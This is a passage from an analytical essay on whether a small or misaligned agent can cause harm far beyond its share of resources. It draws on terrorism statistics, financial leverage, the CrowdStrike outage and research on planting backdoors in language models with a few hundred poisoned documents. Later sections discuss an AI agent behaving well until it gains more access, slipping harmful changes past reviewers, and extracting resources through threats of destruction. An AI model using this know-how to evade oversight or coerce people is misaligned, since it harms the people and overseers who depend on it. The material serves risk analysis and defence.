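| 11 September 2001 | $0.4–0.5 million | $29.4 billion | 59,000–74,000 | $110 billion in lost output; up to $8 trillion in government spending | Good for the plot and property; poor for the response |
| Love Bug | $10,000 (assumed) | $5–15 billion, including some response costs | 500,000–1.5 million | Not separated | Poor |
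| Red Sea attacks | $100 million (assumed) | $185 million (assumed values) | About 2 | About $8 billion from two items | Good for ships and deaths; poor for Houthi spending |
| Aum Shinrikyo | $30 million | $56 million, without injuries | About 2 | No good estimate | Good for deaths; poor for spending and injuries |

The direct ratios differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. Al-Qaeda and de Guzman used other people's aircraft and computers to cause damage, whereas Aum and the Houthis had to make or buy their weapons. Money and scientific training did not guarantee a high ratio, and de Guzman, who had the fewest resources, had the highest.

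### The groups nobody remembers

These cases are famous because they did great damage or drew a lot of attention, so we can't use them to estimate what small hostile groups achieve on average. Suppose 1,000 groups each spend $500,000, and one of them does $30 billion of damage while the others do none. The successful group's damage ratio is 60,000, but the ratio for all 1,000 groups together is 60.

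Most terrorist groups achieve very little. Only 39% of the 395 terrorist organisations operating between 1998 and 2005 had killed anyone, according to *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak*. Maryland Today reports that fewer than half of the 2,337 groups active between 1970 and 2015 had more than one recorded attack, and only 16% had ten or more. These counts leave out people who wanted to do harm but never carried out an attack.

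The typical attack does little damage too. Most attacks kill nobody, and about 1% kill 25 people or more, according to Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths*. We would conclude that terrorism does almost no harm if we judged it by the typical attack, and we would greatly overestimate the danger from most groups if we judged them by 11 September.

### Why the average depends on rare events

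Clauset and colleagues studied 28,445 terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. About a third, 9,101, killed at least one person. Those attacks killed 4.35 people on average, but the deadliest, on the World Trade Center, killed 2,749, about 7% of the deaths in the data.

The researchers found that deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve. They note that if Americans' heights followed the same kind of distribution, with roughly the real average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

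For attacks that killed at least 12 people, a power law fits the data well. The frequency of attacks with x deaths is proportional to x^−α, with α = 2.38, so the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^−1.38. Attacks that kill at least 10x people are therefore about 1/24 as common as attacks that kill at least x (10^1.38 ≈ 24). Under a bell curve, the deadlier attacks would be rare enough to ignore.

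Of the deadly attacks, 547 (6%) killed 12 people or more. Under the fitted power law, these attacks would average 12 × 1.38/0.38, or about 44 deaths each, and together would account for roughly 60% of all the deaths in the data.

We can also use this power law to estimate how unlikely 11 September was. An attack that kills at least 12 people has a chance of (2,749/12)^−1.38, or about 1 in 1,800, of killing at least 2,749. Among 547 such attacks, the expected number that deadly is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about 26%.

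Clauset and Woodard (2012) made a more careful calculation in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They removed the 11 September attack from a larger dataset, repeatedly resampled the remaining events and fitted several possible distributions. They found an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that size between 1968 and 2007. Although the 11 September attack killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack, it was not a statistical outlier.

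The exact shape of the tail is uncertain. The 2007 study rejected one common alternative to the power law, but Clauset and Woodard could not statistically distinguish the two. The general pattern also appears in later data. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) found a power law in deaths per attack from 2002 to 2014, and *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) found similar heavy tails in some of the worst-hit countries.

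Rare events matter even more for chemical and biological attacks. Clauset and colleagues had data on only 19, which killed or injured an average of 274 people. Without the Tokyo attack, whose figure is disputed, the average is 11. The power law that fits all 19 has an exponent of 1.5, and a power law with an exponent of 2 or less has no finite average. The true average must be finite because the world's population is, but 19 attacks are too few to estimate it.

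### Do larger groups do more damage per person?

Clauset and Woodard cite earlier work showing that the power law seems to hold regardless of a group's size, age or experience. But Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) found in *The Nature of the Beast* that larger groups kill more people in total, and that a group's ideology, alliances and control of territory also matter. The two findings are compatible if larger groups attack more often but each attack is no deadlier.

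If the number of attacks is proportional to a group's resources, its expected harm is a constant multiple of its share. That multiple can be large, but harm still rises linearly with share. Many groups never kill anyone, which is evidence against such a simple rule, since some of them may be too weak to attack at all.

The data also allow a rough estimate of the constant. The attacks between 1968 and 2006 killed about 39,600 people. At $2.8 million per death, this is $111 billion, or $2.9 billion a year. Counting deaths alone, the average damage ratio for terrorism was therefore above 1 only if the world's terrorist groups together spent less than $2.9 billion a year, which is about a hundred times al-Qaeda's income.

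Most groups were much poorer than al-Qaeda, but a few were richer, so the average ratio may have been near 1 or several times that. The ratio would be lower if we valued each death by local earnings, since most victims earned far less than people who worked in Manhattan, and higher if we included property damage, injuries and the cost of the response. Terrorists as a group may therefore not have done much more direct damage than their share of resources would suggest, though a few did vastly more.

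### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Past averages would be a poor guide if a new technology made extreme destruction easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Governments would have struggled to keep the method secret or to remove the materials, and at least some people would have used such a bomb. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is difficult to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists had studied the question.

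Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, the urn contains at least one. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

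That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

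Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would cause mass destruction even if it ruined their own lives. One of the dangers he describes, a Type-1 vulnerability, arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people are very likely to devastate civilisation. The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to do this. If a team of five could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could release a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

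A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose one in a million of the people who could use a weapon would actually do so.

| People able to use it | Attackers expected | Chance of at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

If each attacker destroys one city, the expected harm is proportional to the number of people who have the weapon, and with 100 million people we should expect to lose 100 cities. If a single attack is enough to devastate the world, 5 million people with the weapon are nearly as dangerous as 100 million.

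A team of five is less than a billionth of humanity. If it killed 15% of the world's population, the share killed would be about 250 million times the team's share of the population. No reasonable measure of the team's resources would make that harm proportional to them.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical in his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People often warn that technology lets small groups do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers, but he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of these harms. He also warned against basing policy on unlikely, extreme cases.

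Terrorism data give Hanson some support. Clauset and colleagues found that the most severe attacks came about as often after 1998 as they had between 1977 and 1997. Most of the growth in the number of attacks came from smaller ones. But attacks in industrialised countries, though rarer, tended to be more severe. Raising the casualty threshold tenfold made attacks about ten times rarer there, compared with 32 times rarer elsewhere. This could be because advanced technology makes greater damage possible, or because terrorists choose those countries for political reasons. Clauset and colleagues think politics must matter, since eight countries suffered 84% of the attacks in the industrialised group.

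### Could AI raise the damage ratio?

Aum Shinrikyo had money, people and the desire to kill, but not enough practical skill. If AI can supply that skill, a similar group could do much more damage for the same money. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that widely available AI systems that can do the work of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Terrorists could then attempt attacks that only great powers could have carried out before.

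One proposal is for governments to treat AI chips somewhat like uranium, tracking where they are and preventing smuggling. It also calls for protecting trained models from theft and encouraging companies to block malicious use. But a thief can copy an AI model, which isn't true of uranium. If dangerous models become cheap enough to train, controls on the best chips won't be sufficient either.

The evidence up to 2026 doesn't show a large increase in what small attackers achieve. AI didn't significantly help the novices in the laboratory trial, and attackers still exploit about the same small fraction of a growing number of recorded software flaws. Besides its problems with skill, the Aum cult had to work in secret, and it attacked Tokyo in a hurry because it expected a police raid. AI advice doesn't remove these difficulties, and, as Boaz Barak argues, defenders can use AI too.

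This evidence mostly concerns typical attackers, but the main danger may come from rare, extremely deadly attacks. For attacks that kill at least ten people, Clauset and Woodard estimated that the number of deaths follows a power law with an exponent of 2.4. If AI slightly increased the share of these attacks that are extremely deadly, the exponent would be lower.

| Exponent | Typical (median) deaths | Average deaths | Attacks that kill at least 1,000 |
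|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 16 | 35 | 1 in 630 |
| 2.2 | 18 | 60 | 1 in 250 |
| 2.1 | 19 | 110 | 1 in 160 |

Between the first row and the last, the typical attack kills only about three more people, but the average death toll triples. The change would also be hard to detect, because by the usual formula for the uncertainty in such an exponent, it would take about 200 of these attacks to distinguish 2.2 from 2.4. The lack of a trend that Hanson pointed to is therefore only weak evidence against a recent change, and no evidence against a future change caused by a technology that nobody has used yet.

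A misaligned AI might also be part of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's argument relies on very few people wanting to destroy civilisation. Among AI systems with the same training, the fraction with that aim could be close to zero or close to one.

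## Controlling more than one owns

The 11 September hijackers and Onel de Guzman took control of other people's property by force or trickery, but people also hand over control willingly. Banks lend money, companies let a supplier's software run on their machines, and users give AI systems access to their accounts. A misaligned agent that owns 1% of all resources, or none, could therefore control much more than it owns.

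### Borrowed money

An investor's equity is what it would have left after selling everything and repaying its debts. Its leverage is the value of its assets divided by its equity. With equity E and leverage L, it holds assets worth LE. If their price falls by a fraction f, it loses fLE. The investor's own equity absorbs the loss until nothing remains, and its lenders bear the rest. The loss passed to others is therefore

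E(fL − 1)

when fL is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. The next table shows the effect of a 10% fall on an investor with one unit of equity.

| Leverage | Assets | Total loss | Loss passed to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 4 |

If an investor's assets fall by a fraction f, others lose money only if the investor's leverage (assets divided by equity) exceeds 1/f. For a given leverage, the loss to others is proportional to the investor's equity, so borrowing increases the harm but the harm still scales linearly with equity. For example, an investor with 1% of all wealth and leverage of 25 holds assets worth 25% of all wealth. A 10% fall in those assets loses 2.5% of all wealth, of which the investor absorbs 1% and others lose 1.5%.

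This formula shows who bears a loss, but part of that loss would have happened anyway, because lenders who had bought the assets themselves would also have lost money when prices fell. Leverage does additional harm by forcing investors to sell. If lenders insist that leverage stay at L, then after a small fall f an investor with equity E must sell assets worth fL(L − 1)E. After a 1% fall, an investor with one unit of equity must sell 0.2 units at leverage of 5, but 6 units at leverage of 25. Forced sales therefore grow thirtyfold when leverage grows fivefold, and they push prices down further for everyone who holds the same assets.

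Most hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients) borrow little. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), found that a large majority of those that reported their accounts had leverage below 2. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an extreme exception. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its equity to $4.8 billion, but apparently kept its positions as large as before. By the end of August 1998 it held over $125 billion of assets, about 26 times its equity at the start of the year.

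On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. It had $2.3 billion of equity left and assets worth about 54 times that, so a further loss of 2% on its assets would have wiped out its equity. The fund estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted.

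Archegos, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, borrowed from several banks to build huge positions in shares, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that investigated the case for Credit Suisse. At its peak, Archegos was worth more than $36 billion and had $160 billion of exposure to share prices, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It failed in March 2021, when the prices of its shares fell and it couldn't give its lenders the extra collateral they demanded. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, and the total loss was about $10 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Credit Suisse management lashed over Archegos bloodbath* (2021).

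| | LTCM | Archegos |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | $4.8 billion in January 1998, $2.3 billion by the end of August | $36 billion at its peak |
| Exposure | $125 billion | $160 billion |
| Leverage | 26, later 54 | 4.4 |
| Others' direct losses | $3–5 billion feared, but avoided | About $10 billion |
| Fall that would explain these losses | 4–6% | 29% |

The last row comes from the leverage formula, using LTCM's equity at the end of August. Archegos had much lower leverage than LTCM but did more direct harm, because its assets could fall much further. About 80% of the positions on LTCM's balance sheet were in government bonds of rich countries, whose prices normally move little. Archegos had concentrated on a few companies, including ViacomCBS, which lost about half its value in a week.

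Neither case shows a very large damage ratio. LTCM's default might have cost its trading partners 0.6 to 1 times its January 1998 equity. The banks' losses from Archegos were 0.3 times its peak equity. But Archegos had been worth only $1.5 billion a year earlier, and its own buying had helped raise the prices of the shares it held. If we divide by that earlier equity, the ratio is almost 7. These figures leave out the effects on other investors and on the supply of credit, which the Working Group considered potentially more serious than the direct losses.

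LTCM could borrow so much partly because nobody outside the fund limited its total borrowing. It traded securities with about 75 lenders and had derivatives contracts, whose value depends on other prices, with about 50 firms. Each firm limited only its own dealings with the fund. A misaligned agent could also borrow from many lenders to control more than any one of them would allow.

### Why the banks rescued one fund and not the other

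In September 1998, fourteen firms put $3.6 billion into the hedge fund LTCM in return for 90% of it. They paid an average of $257 million, while some expected to lose $300 million to $500 million if it defaulted. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted their talks and encouraged them to find the least disruptive solution, but the firms used their own money. They agreed only after another group's offer to buy LTCM's portfolio had failed.

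The firms had reason to cooperate because none of them could easily escape alone. LTCM's positions were too large to sell quickly when few people were buying, and a rushed sale would have reduced the value of the firms' own investments. They had already lost money in August and feared that a default would worsen a general panic.

The banks that had lent to Archegos faced a different choice because its exposure was to shares traded on stock exchanges, which a bank could sell in large blocks within hours. Some of the banks discussed an orderly joint sale, but others started selling at once.

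Suppose two banks would each lose $2 billion if both sold slowly and $3 billion if both rushed. If only one rushed, it would lose nothing and the other would lose $5 billion. Each bank does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush, and each loses $1 billion more than if they had cooperated.

The losses were very uneven, as this explanation predicts. Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street rivals. It had also worsened its position by returning $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the collapse, as BNN Bloomberg reported. Financial markets were also much calmer than in 1998, so the banks had less reason to fear that one default would bring down the rest of the system.

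### A place in a shared system

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024). But airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off air, and many people couldn't use healthcare or banking services. Microsoft said the effects were so broad because CrowdStrike's customers "run many critical services" (Insurance Journal, 2024).

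Counting machines is therefore a poor way to measure share. If 1% of computers each support 50 times as much economic activity as an ordinary computer, together they support 0.5/(0.99 + 0.5), or 34%, of all activity.

A small failure can also stop a service that needs many machines at once. If 1% of machines fail at random, a service that needs 100 particular machines has a 63% chance of stopping. Giving each machine a spare cuts that chance to 1%, provided the spares fail independently. A spare that runs the same faulty software will fail at the same time, just as many copies of one AI model can fail together.

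CrowdStrike owned almost none of the computers it crashed, but it could affect them all because its customers had agreed to run its updates automatically. The outage was an accident, and the company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, although many machines had to be repaired by hand. Someone who wanted to do harm might have used the same access to erase data, which would have been much harder to reverse.

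### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Someone who plants documents there might give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, so attacking a larger model, which trains on more text, would take more planted documents.

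Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in the training data. The documents were intended to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models received proportionally more ordinary text, and some of the smaller ones received half or double the usual amount.

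In the next table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or parts of words.

| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Planted share with 250 documents | Backdoor with 100 documents | Backdoor with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | No | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | No | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | No | Yes |
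| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | No | Yes |

So the threshold for this attack is a number of documents, not a share of the data. It is between 100 and 250 documents for every model, even though 250 documents make up a share more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. A likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned.

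The researchers got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also planted examples in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses less data, and raising the number of clean examples there from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the largest model was small by current standards. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic also argued that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any documents into the training data, not producing enough of them.

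*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this obstacle by simulating one way to plant text on other people's websites. About 0.13% of attempts would get through the collection and filtering of web pages, so an attacker would need about 770 attempts for each document that reached the model. That makes the attack harder, but the number of attempts needed still doesn't rise in proportion to the size of the model's training data.

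### When the number matters and when the share does

Later experiments support the finding for some behaviours but not all. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that an attack's success depended on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data, although no attack succeeded with fewer than 750. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by contrast, the effect of a different attack depended on the percentage of examples that were planted.

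More complex behaviour seems to need far more planted text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that made computer-operating models run an attacker's command. When they planted 0.1% of the training data, the backdoor survived all the later training. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts with one trigger and 10% with another.

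Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of planted text with the less effective trigger. In single training runs, the success rate fell from 20% with 0.1% planted text to 1.4% with 0.0005%, or about 2,500 documents. Cutting the planted text by a factor of 200 reduced success by a factor of only 14. The curve looks concave, though the results at the lowest shares were noisy.

These studies give conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the more effective trigger's success rate rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, and found that larger models kept less of this bias after further training. All of these models were far smaller than the leading ones, so neither trend is strong evidence about the systems that most people use.

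Harm can even rise as the planted share of the training data falls. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 planted examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared. These examples had no effect on their own. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared. The model seems to learn from the clean examples that the name is what matters, because they differ from the planted ones mainly in lacking it. Unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect.

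General damage to a model does depend on the share of its training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data without aiming for any particular behaviour. The loss of quality was roughly proportional to the corrupted share raised to some power, which changed with model size and training length. To make a model worse at everything, an attacker has to compete with all the clean data, which may not be necessary for planting a single hidden behaviour.

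### Access without ownership

AI systems own nothing, but they already have access to a great deal. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents can make purchases through any accounts their users connect. If a system's share of resources is measured by ownership, the proportionality assumption implies that these systems can do no harm, because their share is zero.

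If people delegate enough to AI systems, they can own most resources without controlling most of them. Suppose people own 99% of all resources but let AI systems manage half of what they own. If those systems turned out to be misaligned, misaligned agents would control about half of all resources, even though people would still appear to hold 99%.

However, total access overstates the danger when people check what an agent does. Suppose an AI system writes nearly all of a company's code, and reviewers catch 95% of harmful changes. If the system can keep trying after each failure, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful change through in 20 attempts. If the company instead removes the system the first time reviewers catch it, the chance that it ever succeeds is 5%, about 13 times smaller, even though its access and the reviewers' skill are the same.

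A better measure is therefore how much an agent can affect before somebody stops it, less whatever people can recover afterwards. For an agent with access to a bank account, the loss is at most

min(V, ct) × (1 − r),

where V is the money in the account, c is the most the agent can spend per day without approval, t is the number of days before someone notices, and r is the fraction that the bank can recover. The next table assumes an account with $5,000, of which the bank can recover half of whatever the agent takes.

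| Daily limit | Days before someone notices | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | $2,500 |
| $200 | 3 | $300 |
| $200 | 30 | $2,500 |
| $50 | 30 | $750 |

A daily limit of $200 prevents most of the loss if the user notices within three days, but none of it if the user takes a month to notice. Access limits and quick detection are much more useful together than alone.

Limits on each account also don't limit the total loss. If 10,000 people use the same agent and all its copies misbehave at once, a loss of $300 each adds up to $3 million. A bank or the agent's developer could reduce the total by watching for unusual spending across all the accounts and freezing them together.

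An agent's permissions may understate what it can reach, because it might find a software flaw or persuade someone to give it more access. Measuring reach also works better for destruction than for displacement, because people can withdraw access, as the banks did when they sold off Archegos's positions. An agent that wants lasting influence needs resources that others can't easily take back, so for displacement, what it can keep is a better guide than what it can reach for a few days.

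Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access that a task requires, isolating them from the rest of the system, and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures don't require knowing whether an agent has a backdoor or what triggers it. Automatic checks can also help, such as a monitor Pallakonda and colleagues tested that examined each action before it ran. It caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.7% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious actions used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch those that use other commands.

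Pallakonda and colleagues note that users may review each of an agent's actions at first, then switch to automatic approval once it has a good record. An agent could exploit this by behaving well until it had enough access. It would still own nothing, and its list of permissions might not change, but it could do more before anyone stopped it.

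## Bargaining with an agent that can destroy

An agent that couldn't keep what it seized might still gain by threatening to destroy it. In one of Christiano's examples, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split with the other 99%. If the majority gives in, the minority ends up with half of all resources, fifty times its original share. The majority has no matching threat, because it would lose 99% of all resources if the world were destroyed, while the minority would lose only 1%.

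### What a threat is worth

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out what two people should expect from a deal if both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's wants. He assumed that they wouldn't settle for a deal if another was better for both, that they would gain equally if their positions were symmetrical, and that ruling out deals they wouldn't have chosen wouldn't change the deal they chose. The only deal that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, compared with having no deal.

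If both sides value resources linearly and can transfer them freely, they gain the same amount. Suppose the prize is 1, and without a deal the small agent would have a and the majority b. A deal then creates a gain of 1 − a − b, and the agent gets a plus half of that gain, which is

1/2 + (a − b)/2.

Nash's first paper left out threats by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include threats. Each side first commits to a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. The payoffs a and b are then what each side would have if both carried out their threats.

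The following table applies the formula to an agent with 1 of the world's 100 points of resources.

| What the agent can do | Agent without a deal | Majority without a deal | Agent with a deal | Majority with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its own share | 1 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Destroy 40 of the majority's points at no cost to itself | 1 | 59 | 21 | 79 |
| Destroy everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

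If the agent has a share s and can destroy D of the majority's resources by giving up c of its own, it gets s + (D − c)/2. The threat gains it half the difference between the damage to others and the damage to itself, whatever its share. An agent that can destroy 40 points without giving up any of its own gets 20.1 points if it starts with 0.1, about 200 times what it had, and 30 points if it starts with 10, three times what it had.

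The majority can threaten the agent in return, but a small agent has little to lose. If the majority could destroy the agent's single point without losing any of its own, the 21 points in the second case would fall only to 20.5.

Splitting the agent into several can leave the majority with less. Nash's rule also works for more than two bargainers, and it gives them equal shares if they would all get nothing without a deal. So a majority that bargains as one party with ten separate agents, each able to destroy everything, keeps only an eleventh of the prize. The majority can also gain by splitting. If its 99 points belonged to 99 separate bargainers, each able to block the deal, there would be 100 equal parties, and a single destructive agent would get 1 point. The even split between the majority and one agent therefore depends on the majority bargaining as one party, as well as on the agent's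 power to destroy.

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) report experiments in which changes in either side's payoff without a deal had only about half the effect the formula predicts. This doesn't necessarily help the majority. If both sides start from what they currently own, the power to destroy 40 points brings the agent 10 extra points instead of 20, so it ends up with 11. If they start from an even split, the agent's weaker position lowers its share by only half as much as the formula predicts, so it gets 35.5 points instead of 21.

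### Whether the majority should pay

Once the majority has refused, the agent gains nothing by carrying out its threat. In the third case it would also lose its own point. Nash's model avoids this problem by assuming that nobody can back out, but a real agent would need something to make it follow through, such as an automatic trigger, a reputation to protect or a lack of concern for its own survival.

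The majority may still want to hand over some resources if it is unsure. Suppose it thinks it would lose its 99 points with probability p if it refused. If it cares only about expected resources, it should hand over up to 99p points. An even split would take 49 of its points, so it should accept that demand only if p is above about 49%. A smaller demand can succeed with a much less credible threat. At a probability of 10%, the majority should hand over up to 9.9 points, and at 1% almost a full point, which would nearly double the agent's resources.

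This calculation assumes that the agent makes only one demand, but it normally keeps its power to destroy after the majority gives in. If it demands and gets a tenth of the majority's remaining points every year, the majority will have about 35 of its 99 points after ten years. Giving in also encourages other agents to acquire the same power. If the majority is known to refuse, an agent that threatens only for gain has no reason to start.

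Always refusing is dangerous if the agent has already committed to carrying out its threat. The majority could instead give in so rarely that the agent expects to lose by making threats. Suppose the agent demands 2 points and would lose its own point if it destroyed everything. If the majority agrees 49% of the time, the agent can expect 0.98 points, less than the 1 it has. If the agent demands 50 points, the majority must agree less than 2% of the time. This works only if the agent loses something by carrying out its threat. If it can destroy 40 of the majority's points and keep its own, it gains from making the threat whenever there is any chance that the majority will agree.

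The majority's promise to refuse also has a credibility problem. If the agent really will destroy everything, the majority would rather break its promise and lose 49 points than keep it and lose 99. An agent that expects this has a reason to commit itself first.

Forethought points out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. A law against extortion might help, but Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented it, or that such a system would last.

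*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* looks for bargaining rules that give threats less influence. One difficulty is that destroying something can be hard to distinguish from refusing to sell it. A baker with a fresh loaf can sell it or throw it away. If a rule gives him nothing for agreeing not to destroy the loaf, it may also reduce the price he can get for it to almost nothing.

### Fragile people and reckless agents

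Because people depend on living bodies and ecosystems, an AI may be able to make a one-sided threat. If it could release a plague that destroyed 40 of everyone else's points but left its computers running, it would be like the agent that gets 21 points. If its computers would fail without people to maintain them, it would lose its own point too. Under the formula, it would still get 20.5 points, but its threat would be much less believable.

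Christiano's remedy is to store people and revive them later, while AI systems look after their interests. This would be less useful against a sudden attack, because people would have to prepare the storage in advance.

An agent can also endanger everyone without making a threat. Suppose a risky project would double an agent's influence if it succeeded and destroy the world if it failed. An agent with 1% of all influence that cared only about its expected influence would accept any chance of failure below 50%. A majority with the other 99% would accept at most a 1% chance of destroying the world to gain the last 1%, because it has much more to lose.

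If the small agent goes ahead with a 40% chance of failure, the expected loss from destruction alone is 40% of everything. Its bad aims matter here because it places no value on what happens to anyone else. An agent with the same 1% of resources that cared about the other 99% would turn the project down.

Christiano doubts that such recklessness matters much. It gives an agent an advantage only if some projects offer large gains in influence at a high risk to the whole world. If the quickest ways to gain influence are fairly safe, cautious agents can use them too. But even one such high-risk project would make the expected harm far larger than the agent's share of resources.

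### What nuclear threats have achieved

Nuclear weapons offer the best historical evidence about threats of extreme destruction. A state can use them to stop others from doing something (deterrence) or to make others give something up (compellence). The agent in Christiano's example needs compellence.

Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more than 200 compellent military threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states (*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, 2013). They argue that such threats work best when the state can seize what it wants by force and would face few bad consequences for carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to conquest, and using them has severe consequences for the state that does so.

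Nuclear states succeeded in 20% of their attempts to coerce other states, and non-nuclear states in 32%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of a later book by Sechser and Fuhrmann. Much of that difference seems to come from the years before nuclear weapons existed. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* reports that non-nuclear states have succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts since 1945, or 23%.

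The same article argues, from the same data, that the balance of nuclear forces does matter. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) takes a position between the two. It finds that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time, and its theory implies that compellence should work better for a state that can inflict much more nuclear damage than its opponent can. A threat is also worth more in Nash's formula when it would do much more damage to others than to the threatener.

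None of these rates measures how much the threatener gained. A state may succeed 30% of the time because it asks for little. The cases also involve governments whose cities could be destroyed in retaliation. A misaligned AI with copies hidden in many places might lose much less by carrying out a threat, so the record may understate what it could extract.

### North Korea

North Korea produces roughly $30 billion a year, about 0.03% of world output. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it had about 60 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and enough material for at least 90. Sixty is 0.5% of the world's 12,187 warheads, about 16 times North Korea's share of output. The estimate has risen by 10 warheads in a year and by 30 since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). *Nuclear Arsenal of North Korea* cites a much higher estimate of 130 to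 150 from RUSI, a British defence institute, which assumes that the country can enrich more uranium.

The nuclear programme has brought North Korea some aid. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. It received oil for several years, but the agreement collapsed before either reactor was finished. Between 1995 and 2008 the United States gave it about $1.3 billion in aid, mainly food and fuel. Some of this was a response to famine and would probably have come without a nuclear programme.

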